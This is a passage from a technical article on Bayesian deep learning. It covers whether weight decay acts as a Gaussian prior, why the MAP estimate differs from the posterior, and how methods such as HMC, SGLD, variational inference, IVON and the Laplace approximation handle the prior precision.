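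A full Bayesian treatment avoids this problem but makes λ irrelevant. A zero-mean Gaussian with equal precision for every weight gives all directions equal probability, whatever its precision. Only the weights' direction affects the output, so the predictions and the marginal likelihood are the same for λ = 1 and λ = 1,000,000.

In actual training, ω still matters, because it changes the speed of learning. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, describe how, crediting earlier work by van Laarhoven. The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is always at right angles to the weight vector, so a gradient step makes the vector longer, as the hypotenuse is longer than the side of a triangle. Decay makes it shorter. If each AdamW step adds a random vector with squared length η²C, where C is the number of weights in the vector, the two effects balance when

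$$\lVert w\rVert^2=(1-\eta\omega)^2\lVert w\rVert^2+\eta^2C\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lVert w\rVert^2\approx\frac{\eta C}{2\omega}$$

The typical weight therefore has size $\sqrt{\eta/(2\omega)}$. With η = 0.001 and ω = 0.1 this is 0.07, and the direction of the weight vector turns by about 0.2 degrees per step. Raising ω shortens the vector, so steps of the same length turn it further, which raises the effective learning rate.

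The Gaussian prior would give the weights a variance of 1/(Nω), while this balance gives η/(2ω), which does not depend on N. Both variances shrink as ω grows, so seeing smaller weights under stronger decay is not evidence that weight decay is acting as a Gaussian prior.

The rotation explanation is disputed. Kosson and colleagues argue that AdamW outperforms Adam with an L2 penalty partly because it rotates all neurons at a similar rate. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, tested this by removing the growth in weight length caused by the part of each update perpendicular to the weights. An image classifier trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the data) reached 77.15% accuracy with this change and 77.45% with standard AdamW. Chou also derives the same equilibrium weight size from a weaker assumption, that updates become independent of the weights. The formula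 for that size can therefore hold in layers that are not scale-invariant, even if balanced rotation is unimportant.

### Weights as a moving average

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, start from the same rearrangement as the Frank–Wolfe argument. The AdamW update equals

$$w_t=(1-\eta\omega)\,w_{t-1}+\eta\omega\,q_t,\qquad q_t=-\frac{1}{\omega}\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

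This is an exponential moving average of the scaled updates $q_t$. It covers roughly the last 1/(ηω) steps, or 10,000 steps for η = 0.001 and ω = 0.1, and stronger decay shortens this window.

For fully scale-invariant networks, they prove that the product ηω and the ratio of the first learning rate to the initial weight scale determine the whole training run, up to a rescaling of the weights (and of ε). Doubling the learning rate and the initial weights while halving ω therefore gives the same network outputs at every step. Under λ = Nω, the two runs' prior precisions would differ by a factor of two.

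With batch size $B$, an epoch takes N/B steps, so the memory in epochs is

$$\tau=\frac{B}{\eta\omega N}$$

Wang and Aitchison hypothesised that the best τ stays the same as the data set grows. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on subsets of downscaled ImageNet ranging from 80,000 to 1.28 million images, with batches of 100, an initial learning rate of 0.001 and values of ω from 0.001 to 1,000. The best ω fell steeply as the subsets grew, while the best τ stayed much more stable. They found the same pattern when they trained a 124-million-parameter language model on a quarter, a half and all of a web text collection, though with only one run per setting.

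Solving for ω gives

$$\omega=\frac{B}{\eta\tau N}$$

At a fixed learning rate, batch size and τ, the best ω falls as 1/N. A fixed Gaussian prior also requires ω to fall as 1/N, so an experiment that varies only the amount of data can't separate the two accounts. A fixed prior would keep Nω constant when the batch size or learning rate changes, but here Nω equals B/(ητ). For B = 100, η = 0.001 and a memory of one epoch, that is 100,000. Doubling the batch size doubles this "precision" and doubling the learning rate halves it, although neither change affects which weights were plausible before training.

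Varying the learning rate η distinguishes the prior account of weight decay from the moving-average account. A prior gives no reason to change the decay coefficient ω with η, whereas under the moving-average account ηω should stay fixed. Wang and Aitchison cite an earlier language-model study in which the final loss depended much less on the learning rate when ηω stayed fixed than when ω did. Loshchilov and Hutter's result that the best decay falls with the number of updates is harder to explain under either account. More passes over the same images should not change a prior, nor should they change the best averaging timescale τ if that is a constant number of epochs.

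The way weight decay scales with model width can also look like the effect of a Gaussian prior. A common recipe for scaling up networks lowers the learning rate in proportion to width, so keeping the memory constant requires ω to rise in proportion to width. Wang and Aitchison found this scaling in image and language models, but a Gaussian prior with variance inversely proportional to width would require it too. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) instead recommends scaling ω with the square root of the width, and reproduces this rule in a model trained on random data. Since random data contain nothing to learn, the rule is more likely to come from the architecture and the optimiser than from prior knowledge about good weights.

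### Decay in language-model pretraining

Language-model pretraining is the hardest case for the prior interpretation. The loss is an average over tokens (the words and word fragments that the model predicts), so N is the number of training tokens. Developers commonly use ω = 0.1, and the largest openly documented runs use tens of trillions of tokens. With ω = 0.1 and ten trillion tokens, the naive reading gives

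$$\lambda=10^{13}\times0.1=10^{12},\qquad\frac{1}{\sqrt\lambda}=10^{-6}$$

a prior standard deviation of one millionth.

Trained weights are far larger than the naive prior implies. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) trained a 932-million-parameter model on 197 billion tokens using Muon with ω = 0.1. The naive prior standard deviation is 0.000007, but the typical weight at the end of training was about 0.029, some 4,000 times larger. If all the weights had this size, the L2 penalty would be about 39,000, compared with a loss of 2.7. Setting every weight to zero would remove the penalty and raise the loss only to about 10.8, the loss from guessing uniformly among roughly 50,000 possible tokens. The trained network is therefore very far from the MAP estimate for this prior.

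Weight decay seems to affect the loss much more like a change in learning rate than like a Gaussian prior. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, define the effective learning rate of a weight matrix as the learning rate η divided by the matrix's Euclidean norm. They trained pairs of models with different learning rates and weight norms but the same effective learning rate at every step. Across 26 comparisons, covering several architectures, data sets and optimisers, the loss curves differed by a median of 0.0025 and always by less than 0.005. Changing only the random seed in their main setting moved the loss by more than 0.01.

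They then tested weight decay itself. They trained one 124-million-parameter model with ω = 0.1 and another with no decay and a learning rate adjusted to match the first model's effective learning rate. The two loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average. Without decay or adjustment, the weights keep growing and the effective learning rate falls too early. Decay keeps the effective learning rate higher for longer. The larger steps add noise, so the loss is higher at first, but later it is lower.

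Scale invariance alone doesn't explain how close the match is. Transformers are not exactly scale-invariant. Liu and colleagues removed some of the normalisation layers and then fixed the adjustable gains of the rest. Fixing the gains made the network more scale-invariant but raised the mismatch to 0.018. The researchers do not identify the mechanism.

Other researchers treat the prior's pull towards zero as a defect. Apte shows that gradient descent with constant decay can settle away from the minimum of the loss, as in the four-point example. To remove this shift, Apte multiplies the decay by the current learning rate divided by its peak value, so decay fades faster as training ends. In four models of 73 to 932 million parameters, this schedule reached the standard run's best loss in 22% to 29% fewer steps. Apte reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, trained its Inkling model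 with the same form of decay.

Chen and colleagues propose a different fix, which applies decay to a weight only when the optimiser's own step is already shrinking it. They report generally lower validation loss with AdamW, Muon and Lion, for models from 338 million to 2 billion parameters. Both fixes keep the stabilising effect of decay but aim for a minimum of the original loss rather than of a penalised loss.

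The best coefficient still depends on the amount of data. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) compared decay settings for a 1-billion-parameter model from the OLMo-2 family. The best ω for validation loss was 0.6 at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.1 at 140, where 0.1 was the smallest of the three values they report comparing. This sixfold drop for seven times the data is close to 1/N scaling. Han and colleagues report that *Power Lines* (2025), a study of scaling laws for decay, also recommends less decay for longer training.

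The 1/N pattern fails when the model grows along with the data. When Llama-2 models grew from 1 to 4 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, the number of training tokens quadrupled. With a fixed prior, the best ω should have dropped from 0.5 to about 0.13, but it rose to 1.0. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tried ω = 0, 0.1 and 0.5 at a fixed learning rate and found that 0.5 clearly helped on short runs. This is easier to explain if decay speeds up learning than if it protects against overfitting, since pretraining rarely repeats its data.

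Networks with matching loss curves can still differ, as Liu and colleagues point out, and weight decay has other effects. Han and colleagues fine-tuned their models on twelve tasks and found that more decay in pretraining helped, even when it made the pretraining loss worse. For reasoning tasks, the best decay coefficient ω was 1.0 at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 at 140 tokens per parameter.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found an effect that resembles a non-Gaussian prior. A transformer's attention layers multiply weight matrices together, and only the product affects the output. For two single weights $a$ and $b$ with product $p$, the smallest possible value of $\frac12(a^2+b^2)$ is $|p|$, reached when the two have equal size. An L2 penalty on the factors therefore acts as an absolute-value penalty on the product, which can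 push the product to exactly zero. For matrices, the same argument gives a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values, which lowers the product's rank.

Kobayashi and colleagues work this out for a linear network with suitably standardised inputs. If a singular value of the target is 0.3 and ω = 0.4, a single penalised matrix learns 0.3/1.4 = 0.21, while a product of two penalised matrices learns zero. They also observed lower rank in attention layers trained with ordinary weight decay, even when the model never saw the same data twice. Low rank can hurt language models, and they found advantages in setting the weight decay of attention layers separately.

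## What does the most probable weight vector leave out?

Even if weight decay acts as a Gaussian prior and training reaches the MAP estimate, that estimate is only a single point of the posterior. Its location depends on how the model is parameterized, and in a large network almost all of the posterior probability lies elsewhere. It also doesn't show how much a prediction would change under other plausible weights.

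### The mode depends on the coordinates

A density is probability per unit of some quantity, so it changes when the quantity is stretched unevenly. Take a positive weight $w$ whose logarithm has a standard normal distribution. Measured in $\log w$, the density peaks at 0, which is $w = 1$. Measured in $w$, the density is

$$p(w)=\frac{1}{w\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(\log w)^2}{2}\right)$$

The factor $1/w$ appears because an interval of fixed width in $\log w$ covers a range of $w$ proportional to $w$. This density peaks at $\log w=-1$, or $w = 0.37$. The two densities have different modes but describe the same distribution, so both give a 51% probability that $w$ lies between 0.5 and 2 and a mean of 1.65 for $w$.

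Changing coordinates from $w$ to $v=g(w)$ subtracts $\log|g'(w)|$ from the log posterior density. If $g$ only rescales the weight, this term is constant and the mode stays at the same weight, so the rescaled layers of Tran and colleagues avoid this problem. If $g$ is curved, the mode moves. In the four-point example, switching to $1/w$ moves the most probable slope from 1.6 to 1.82. With 400 points, it moves only from 1.995 to 1.998.

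Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, point out that a change of coordinates can make any chosen $w_0$ the MAP estimate, whatever the data, because the density in $v=(w-w_0)^3$ is infinite at $w_0$. They also tried a milder change, fitting noisy observations with a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions, once with the weights as coordinates and once with their inverses. With the inverses, the Gaussian prior on $w$ acts like $w^2e^{-w^2/2}$, which is zero at $w=0$ and peaks at ±1.41. This second fit used more of the bumps and gave a rougher curve, although the model and the prior were the same.

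### The most probable function

People usually care about the function that a network computes more than about its weights. Wolpert (1993), in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights*, therefore proposed looking for the most probable function. This adds a correction to the usual objective:

$$\log p(f_w\mid\mathcal{D})=\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)+\log p(w)-\tfrac12\log\det\left(J^\top J\right)+\text{const}$$

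Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs, at a chosen set of inputs, with respect to the weights. Where large changes to the weights barely change the outputs, the determinant is small and the function's density is high.

Wolpert's simplest example is a network whose output for each input is $\tanh(w)$, with a separate weight for each input. Suppose λ = 0.4 and there are no data. The most probable weight is 0, which gives an output of 0. With the correction for the change of variables from weights to outputs, the penalty on the weight becomes $0.2w^2-2\log\cosh w$, which is lowest near $w=\pm5$, where the output is ±0.9999. The tanh maps a wide range of large weights to outputs close to ±1, so the density per unit of output is higher there. At $w=5$ it is about 37 times as high as at $w=0$.

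In networks with several layers, the determinant can be zero, which makes the correction infinite. This happens when the weight leading out of a hidden unit is zero, because the weights leading into it then have no effect, and usually also when two hidden units are identical. The correction favours such networks, which Wolpert saw as an argument for pruning units and sharing weights. But the prior then has to fall to zero at these points, or their infinite density would outweigh any data.

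Averaging over the posterior needs no such correction, because an average weighs functions by their probability, which is the same in any coordinates. Wolpert also showed why the correction can't be absorbed into the prior. Redefining the prior can make the ordinary MAP estimate the most probable function, but it also changes the posterior average.

Qiu and colleagues tried the idea on modern networks, replacing Wolpert's list of inputs with a probability distribution over inputs. They proved that symmetries of the architecture create points of infinite density. Almost all networks have such points, since swapping two hidden units leaves the output of most networks unchanged. Adding a small constant ε to the diagonal of the averaged matrix $J^\top J$ removes these infinities.

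On an artificial regression problem where the assumed prior, noise level and inputs matched the process that generated the data, the most probable function had a lower test error than the function given by the most probable weights. Its training error stayed near the true noise level of 0.1, while ordinary MAP training fitted the noise when data were scarce. The advantage depended on correct assumptions. When Qiu and colleagues assumed ten times too much noise, the correction outweighed the data and the fit was poor, while ordinary MAP training was relatively stable.

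Computing the determinant takes too much computation for a large network, so they approximated the correction with a penalty on how far small random changes to the weights move the outputs. This lowered the error on seven of eight small regression data sets. For a ResNet-50 image classifier pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 96.3% to 96.4% and ECE fell from 2.6% to 2.1%. The approximation assumes that ε is much larger than the eigenvalues of the matrix, which removes most of the variation in the original correction. These results are therefore better evidence for penalising sensitivity to the weights than for seeking the most probable function.

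The most probable function isn't reliably closer to the Bayesian average either. In a model with two adjustable weights, Qiu and colleagues found that it was closer under a wide prior, but the function from the most probable weights was closer under a narrow one. They also question whether the dependence on coordinates matters much in practice, since nobody changes a network's coordinates on the fly and training methods have evolved around the standard ones. That is a fair defence of MAP training as a procedure that works, but it doesn't justify describing the result as the most probable network.

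### Little probability lies near the mode

Draw a million independent weights from the Gaussian prior with λ = 25. Their squared norm is a sum of a million terms that average 1/25, so

$$\lVert w\rVert^2\approx\frac{D}{\lambda}=\frac{10^6}{25}=40{,}000,\qquad\lVert w\rVert\approx200$$

Essentially every draw lies in a thin shell at distance 200 from zero, and the norm has a standard deviation of only about 0.14. The density is still highest at zero, where it exceeds the density in the shell by a factor of $e^{500{,}000}$.

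The probability concentrates in the shell because of the shell's volume. Moving inward by 1%, from a radius of 200 to 198, multiplies the density by $e^{9{,}950}$ but multiplies the volume by $0.99^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about $e^{-10{,}050}$. Together these multiply the probability by about $e^{-100}$. With one weight there is no such effect, and the mode is a reasonable summary of where the probability lies.

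The posterior inherits this geometry wherever the data leave the weights undetermined. As a simplified case, suppose the data fix 100,000 directions in weight space and have no bearing on the other 900,000. The MAP estimate is zero along the undetermined directions, because nothing opposes the prior there. A posterior sample keeps the full prior spread along them. If the MAP estimate has norm 50, a sample has a squared norm of at least

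$$50^2+\frac{900{,}000}{25}=38{,}500$$

and so a norm of about 196. The same λ therefore implies much larger weights in posterior samples than in a MAP estimate. Someone who tried to recover the precision from the MAP weights, as $D/\lVert w\rVert^2$, would get 400 instead of 25.

Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to sample from the posteriors of an image classifier and a text classifier. For most weights, the standard deviation across samples was close to that of the prior. They also tuned the prior precision separately for HMC and for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using validation accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the best precision was 5 for HMC and 10 for SGD. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, it was 40 for HMC and 3 for SGD. Since the best precision for HMC was lower than for SGD on one task and higher on the other, no fixed factor converts a good MAP precision into a good Bayesian one.

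A single posterior sample also fits the data worse than the MAP estimate does. If the posterior is roughly Gaussian, each direction that the data determine well adds about 0.5 to a sample's total training loss. With 10,000 such directions and 40,960 training images, that adds about 0.12 per image. Izmailov and colleagues found that individual HMC samples were worse than SGD solutions. On handwritten digits with heavy added noise, a single sample classified about 20% of images correctly, compared with nearly 60% for SGD. A Bayesian network therefore has to average the predictions of many samples to make up for the weakness of each.

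### Confidence far from the data

A MAP network makes every prediction as if its weights were known exactly. In ReLU networks, this leads to extreme confidence on inputs unlike anything in the training set.

With a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant. The number of patterns is finite, so the units eventually stop switching along any straight line away from the origin, and each class's score then changes at a constant rate. Unless the leading classes change at exactly the same rate, the gap between the top score and the others grows linearly with distance, and the predicted probability of the top class approaches 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that such networks almost always make high-confidence predictions far from the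 data.

The argument requires unbounded inputs. Pixel values are bounded, so an image classifier doesn't reach arbitrarily high confidence in this way, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out. For bounded inputs, Hein and colleagues propose training the network to have low confidence far from the data, without using a posterior. Their method is similar to adversarial training in that it optimises against the worst input in a neighbourhood. It greatly reduced confidence far from the data while maintaining the test error on the original task.

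A distribution over the weights changes the picture because, as in the four-point example, uncertainty about a slope matters more at larger distances. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*, give a standard approximation for two classes. If the score $f(x)$ has a Gaussian distribution with variance $v(x)$ under the posterior, then

$$p(y=1\mid x,\mathcal{D})\approx\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{f(x;w_{\text{MAP}})}{\sqrt{1+\pi v(x)/8}}\right)$$

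where $\text{sigmoid}(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. At distance $r$ along a line, far from the data, the score is about $r\mu$ for some slope μ. If $s$ is the posterior standard deviation of that slope, the variance is about $r^2s^2$. Numerator and denominator then grow at the same rate, and the probability levels off at

$$\text{sigmoid}\left(\sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}}\,\frac{\mu}{s}\right)$$

For μ = 2 and $s$ = 1, ignoring the constant term in the score, the two predictions are:

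| Distance $r$ | MAP network | Averaged over the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.944 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.959 |
| 100 | 1 to 86 decimal places | 0.960 |

Very far away, each sampled network assigns a probability of nearly 1 to one class or the other, so the limit of their average prediction is the posterior probability that the slope is positive. Its exact value here is 0.977, slightly above the approximation.

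This works even if only the last layer has a distribution over its weights. The score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, which grow in proportion to distance, so the uncertainty in the score that comes from those weights grows too. Kristiadi and colleagues credit an earlier paper of theirs with showing that Bayesian networks can mitigate the overconfidence of MAP training. In the calculation above, a Gaussian over the last layer does this by keeping the confidence below a limit that is less than 1, but that limit need not be as low as 0.5, the value that would express ignorance. The limit depends on the ratio μ/$s$, and so partly on λ. Along directions that the data leave undetermined, the posterior standard deviation of a weight is $1/\sqrt\lambda$, so a smaller λ lowers the confidence.

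Two networks can make identical MAP predictions and have different posteriors, so the MAP function alone can't determine how uncertain those predictions should be. Kristiadi and colleagues demonstrate this by adding hidden units with zero outgoing weights to a trained network. The new units leave every MAP prediction unchanged but alter the curvature of the loss. For a single-output network, with a simplified Gaussian posterior and a linear approximation to the network, they prove that the added units never reduce the output variance. They then train these units to raise uncertainty on outlying inputs.

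Sampling the whole posterior can leave a network worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than methods designed for that task. Izmailov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and used the network's confidence to separate CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers. They measured the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image gets higher confidence than a random house-number photograph. It was 0.88 for HMC, which samples the posterior, 0.85 for a deep ensemble, and 0.97 and 0.99 for two methods designed for this task.

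Averaging can also make predictions on familiar inputs less extreme. For some CIFAR-10 test images, Izmailov and colleagues found that the probability of the correct class jumped between nearly 1 and nearly 0 from one HMC sample to the next. If 70% of samples give the correct class probability 0.99 and the rest give it 0.01, the average is about 0.70, which corrects the overconfidence of the individual networks.

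### When the mode is enough

The best argument for using the mode is that finding it takes much less computation than approximating the posterior. On CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues used as much computation for HMC as more than 60 million epochs of SGD would take, whereas they trained the SGD model they compared it with for 500 epochs. Faster approximations to the posterior narrow this gap but do not close it.

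The mode also gives nearly the same prediction as averaging over the posterior when the posterior is narrow. Suppose the MAP score for an input is 2, so the plug-in probability is 88.1%. If the posterior variance of the score is 0.1, the averaged probability is 87.7%, a difference that would change few decisions. If the variance is 10, the averaged probability is 71%. For a well-behaved model with a fixed number of weights, the variance falls roughly as 1/N as data accumulate, and the posterior approaches a Gaussian. Qiu and colleagues note that a network's nonlinearity can still make the two predictions differ at that stage, but this difference also shrinks as the posterior narrows.

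Large networks rarely have a narrow posterior over their weights, as the HMC measurements show. But the variance that matters for prediction is that of the output, and thousands of weights can keep their full prior spread without changing the output. The same network's MAP and Bayesian predictions can therefore agree closely on inputs that resemble the training data and diverge on inputs that don't.

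## How is the full posterior approximated, and where does the prior precision enter?

Averaging over the posterior requires weight vectors drawn from it, or from a distribution close to it. Most methods for getting them start from the negative logarithm of the posterior density, which is, up to a constant,

$$U(w)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

MAP training only looks for the minimum of $U$. The Bayesian methods also need the shape of $U$ around one or more minima, and they require very different amounts of computation. The table shows how much computation Izmailov and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 with 40,960 training images.

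| Method | Training epochs in total | Networks averaged |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 500 | 1 |
| Variational inference | 800 | 50 |
| Deep ensemble | 25,000 | 50 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 50,000 | 4,500 |
| HMC | about 50 million | 720 |

The HMC figure covers only the 720 samples kept. Including the iterations discarded at the start of each chain raises it to more than 60 million.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

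HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape of height $U$. The particle has a momentum $m$, with one entry per weight, and a total energy

$$H(w,m)=U(w)+\tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2$$

One iteration has three steps:

1. Draw every entry of $m$ from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate the motion for a time τ, in τ/Δ steps of size Δ. Each step is
$$m\leftarrow m-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\Delta m,\qquad m\leftarrow m-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w)$$
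3. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1,e^{H_{\text{old}}-H_{\text{new}}})$. Otherwise keep the old ones.

Exact motion conserves $H$, so the third step only corrects for the error from the finite step size. The prior precision λ enters through $U$ and adds λ$w$ to every gradient and a term to the acceptance probability.

Izmailov and colleagues also use λ to set the simulation time:

$$\tau=\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt\lambda}$$

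To see why, suppose that the data leave a weight undetermined, so that only the prior acts on it. The weight then swings like a pendulum:

$$w(t)=w_0\cos(\sqrt\lambda\,t)+\frac{m_0}{\sqrt\lambda}\sin(\sqrt\lambda\,t)$$

At $t=\tau$ the cosine is zero and the sine is one, so the new weight is $m_0/\sqrt\lambda$, a draw from the prior that is independent of $w_0$. The rule suits large networks because most of their weights have roughly the same spread under the posterior as under the prior.

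A small λ makes HMC slow. With Δ = 0.00001, each iteration takes about 70,000 steps at λ = 5 and about 25,000 at λ = 40, the value for the film reviews. Each step needs the gradient over the whole training set. A larger Δ would reduce the number of steps, but Δ must stay small enough for the directions in which $U$ is steepest. When Izmailov and colleagues raised it from 0.00001 to 0.0005, the average acceptance probability fell from 72% to 12.5%. One CIFAR-10 sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips.

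Even with this much computation, the chains may not have converged. For 91% of the predicted class probabilities on CIFAR-10, the variance pooled over several chains was within about 10% of the variance inside each chain, as expected if the chains sampled the same distribution. Some individual weights failed this check badly, so the chains disagreed about parts of weight space while mostly agreeing about predictions.

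### Stochastic-gradient sampling

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) replaces the full gradient with one from a small batch and drops the acceptance step. Write $L_B$ for the mean loss on a batch and $z$ for a vector of standard Gaussian noise. The update is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\left(\nabla L_B(w)+\frac{\lambda}{N}w\right)+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{N}}\;z$$

The first part of the update is SGD with weight decay ω = λ/N, where $N$ is the number of examples. Removing the noise gives MAP training, and multiplying the noise variance by a number $T$ between 0 and 1 gives a "cold" posterior, somewhere between the MAP estimate and the full posterior. With N = 50,000 and η = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.002 per weight and step. The size of the noise also depends on $N$, so miscounting the data changes the width of the sampled distribution.

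In the four-point example, with λ = 1 and gradients over all four points, the update becomes

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta(1.25w-2)+\sqrt{\eta/2}\;z$$

The chain's long-run mean is 1.6 and its long-run variance is $0.5/(2.5-1.5625\eta)$. The variance approaches the correct 0.2 as the step size η shrinks, but is 0.213 at η = 0.1 and 0.267 at η = 0.4. Small batches add more noise and distort the distribution further. Smaller steps reduce both errors, but the chain then moves more slowly.

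How long an SGLD chain must run depends on λ. If the data don't constrain a weight and the chain starts from a fixed value, the weight's variance reaches 86% of its prior variance after N/(ηλ) steps. For N = 50,000, η = 0.1 and λ = 25, that takes 20,000 steps, or 51 epochs with batches of 128. With η = 0.001, it takes more than 5,000 epochs. Izmailov and colleagues ran each SGLD chain for 10,000 epochs, discarded the first 1,000 and kept 900 samples.

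Common variants add momentum, rescale each weight's step as Adam does, or cycle the learning rate so that the chain alternates between moving to new regions and collecting samples. λ still acts as weight decay in all of them.

### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem back into optimisation. It picks a simple family of distributions, usually a Gaussian $q$ with a mean $m_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each weight, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The objective is the ELBO, a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood:

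$$\text{ELBO}=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big]-\text{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$$

The KL divergence measures how far $q$ lies from the prior $p$. For Gaussians it has a closed form, and this is the only place where λ appears:

$$\text{KL}=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{D}\Big[\lambda m_i^2+\lambda\sigma_i^2-1-\log(\lambda\sigma_i^2)\Big]$$

The first term is the L2 penalty applied to the mean, and the others control the width. If the data carry no information about a weight, minimizing the KL term gives $m_i=0$ and $\sigma_i^2=1/\lambda$, which is the prior. If all the widths are fixed at a tiny value, the L2 penalty is the only part of the KL term that still affects training, and the method becomes MAP training.

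Each training step samples one weight vector $w=m+\sigma z$, computes the gradient of the batch loss at $w$, and uses it to update both $m$ and $\sigma$. If the loss is averaged over examples, the KL term must be multiplied by $1/N$, the same factor that connects $\lambda$ to $\omega$. Omitting this factor makes the prior $N$ times too strong. The method stores two numbers per weight instead of one, and sampling noise can slow training.

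On the four-point example, variational inference recovers the exact posterior, with mean 1.6 and variance 0.2. With several weights, the usual approximating family ignores correlations between them, which makes the approximation too narrow. If two weights each have posterior variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the best Gaussian that treats them as independent gives each a variance of only 0.19.

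### IVON, a variational optimiser at about the cost of Adam

Early variational methods did not scale well, and later ones took more computation than ordinary training. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced IVON, an optimiser that works much like Adam. For each weight it keeps a mean $m$, a running average $g$ of the gradient and an estimate $h$ of the curvature of the mean loss. A step consists of the following:

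1. Draw $w=m+\sigma z$ and compute the batch gradient $\hat g$ at $w$.
2. Estimate the curvature as $\hat h=\hat g\,(w-m)/\sigma^2$.
3. Update the running averages $g$ and $h$, with a small correction that keeps $h+\omega$ positive.
4. Update the mean and the width:
$$m\leftarrow m-\alpha\,\frac{g+\omega m}{h+\omega},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(h+\omega)}}$$

Step 2 works because the gradient on a curved loss changes in proportion to the distance from the mean. The step reuses a gradient that training already computes. The earlier optimiser of Osawa and colleagues needed a separate squared gradient for every example. It took 0.68 hours to train a small image classifier, while AdamW and IVON each took 0.38 hours. On language models of 125 and 355 million parameters, IVON took about 20% longer than AdamW.

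The precision of the fitted Gaussian is $1/\sigma^2=Nh+N\omega$, so the prior precision is $\lambda=N\omega$. Unlike AdamW, IVON rescales the decay together with the gradient, so training settles where $\omega m$ balances the average gradient, as a Gaussian prior requires. Shen and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 models with $\omega=10^{-6}$, whereas 0.1 is common for AdamW. The two coefficients do different things, so a gap of this size is unsurprising.

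In practice, IVON training starts with a posterior narrower than the prior. When Shen and colleagues set the initial curvature estimate to 0.001 (a standard deviation of about 0.14 per weight for 50,000 images), a small CIFAR-10 classifier stayed at chance accuracy. With an initial value of 0.5 (a standard deviation of about 0.006), it reached 92.7%. They also set the effective sample size larger than $N$ when fine-tuning on very small data sets, which stabilised training. With ω held fixed, this is the same as sampling from a cold posterior.

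### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It assumes that $U$ is quadratic around the MAP estimate, which makes the posterior Gaussian:

1. Train the network to $w_{\text{MAP}}$.
2. Compute the curvature matrix $C$, the second derivatives of the summed loss at $w_{\text{MAP}}$.
3. Add λ to its diagonal and invert:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\approx\mathcal{N}\big(w_{\text{MAP}},\,(C+\lambda I)^{-1}\big)$$

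Along a direction with curvature $c$, the variance is $1/(c+\lambda)$. In the four-point example, $c=4$ and $\lambda=1$ give the exact variance of 0.2. In a large network, $\lambda$ has a much larger effect on the variance in directions with low curvature. Lowering $\lambda$ from 25 to 5 raises the variance of an undetermined direction ($c=0$) from 0.04 to 0.2, but barely changes the variance of a direction with $c$ = 10,000.

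In the software of Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, the user can change λ after computing $C$, which makes it easy to try many values. However, the centre of the Gaussian is still the MAP estimate for the λ used in training, so the centre and the width may then belong to different priors.

#### Making the curvature usable

Exact second derivatives can be negative if training has stopped short of a minimum, and then $C+\lambda I$ may not define a Gaussian at all. The usual remedy is the Gauss-Newton matrix

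$$G=\sum_{n=1}^{N}J_n^\top\Lambda_nJ_n$$

where $J_n$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights, and $\Lambda_n$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared error and cross-entropy, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $G+\lambda I$ is a valid precision matrix for any positive λ.

As Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, the cost of computing the matrix directly grows quadratically with the number of weights. For ResNet-18, with its 11 million weights, it would have more than 100 trillion entries. There are several ways around this:

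- A diagonal approximation keeps one curvature value per weight and ignores correlations.
- A Kronecker-factored approximation treats each layer separately and replaces its block of $G$ by the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this reduces 69 billion entries to about 524,000. The eigenvalues of the block are products $a_ib_j$ of the eigenvalues of the two factors, so the precision in each direction is $a_ib_j+\lambda$.
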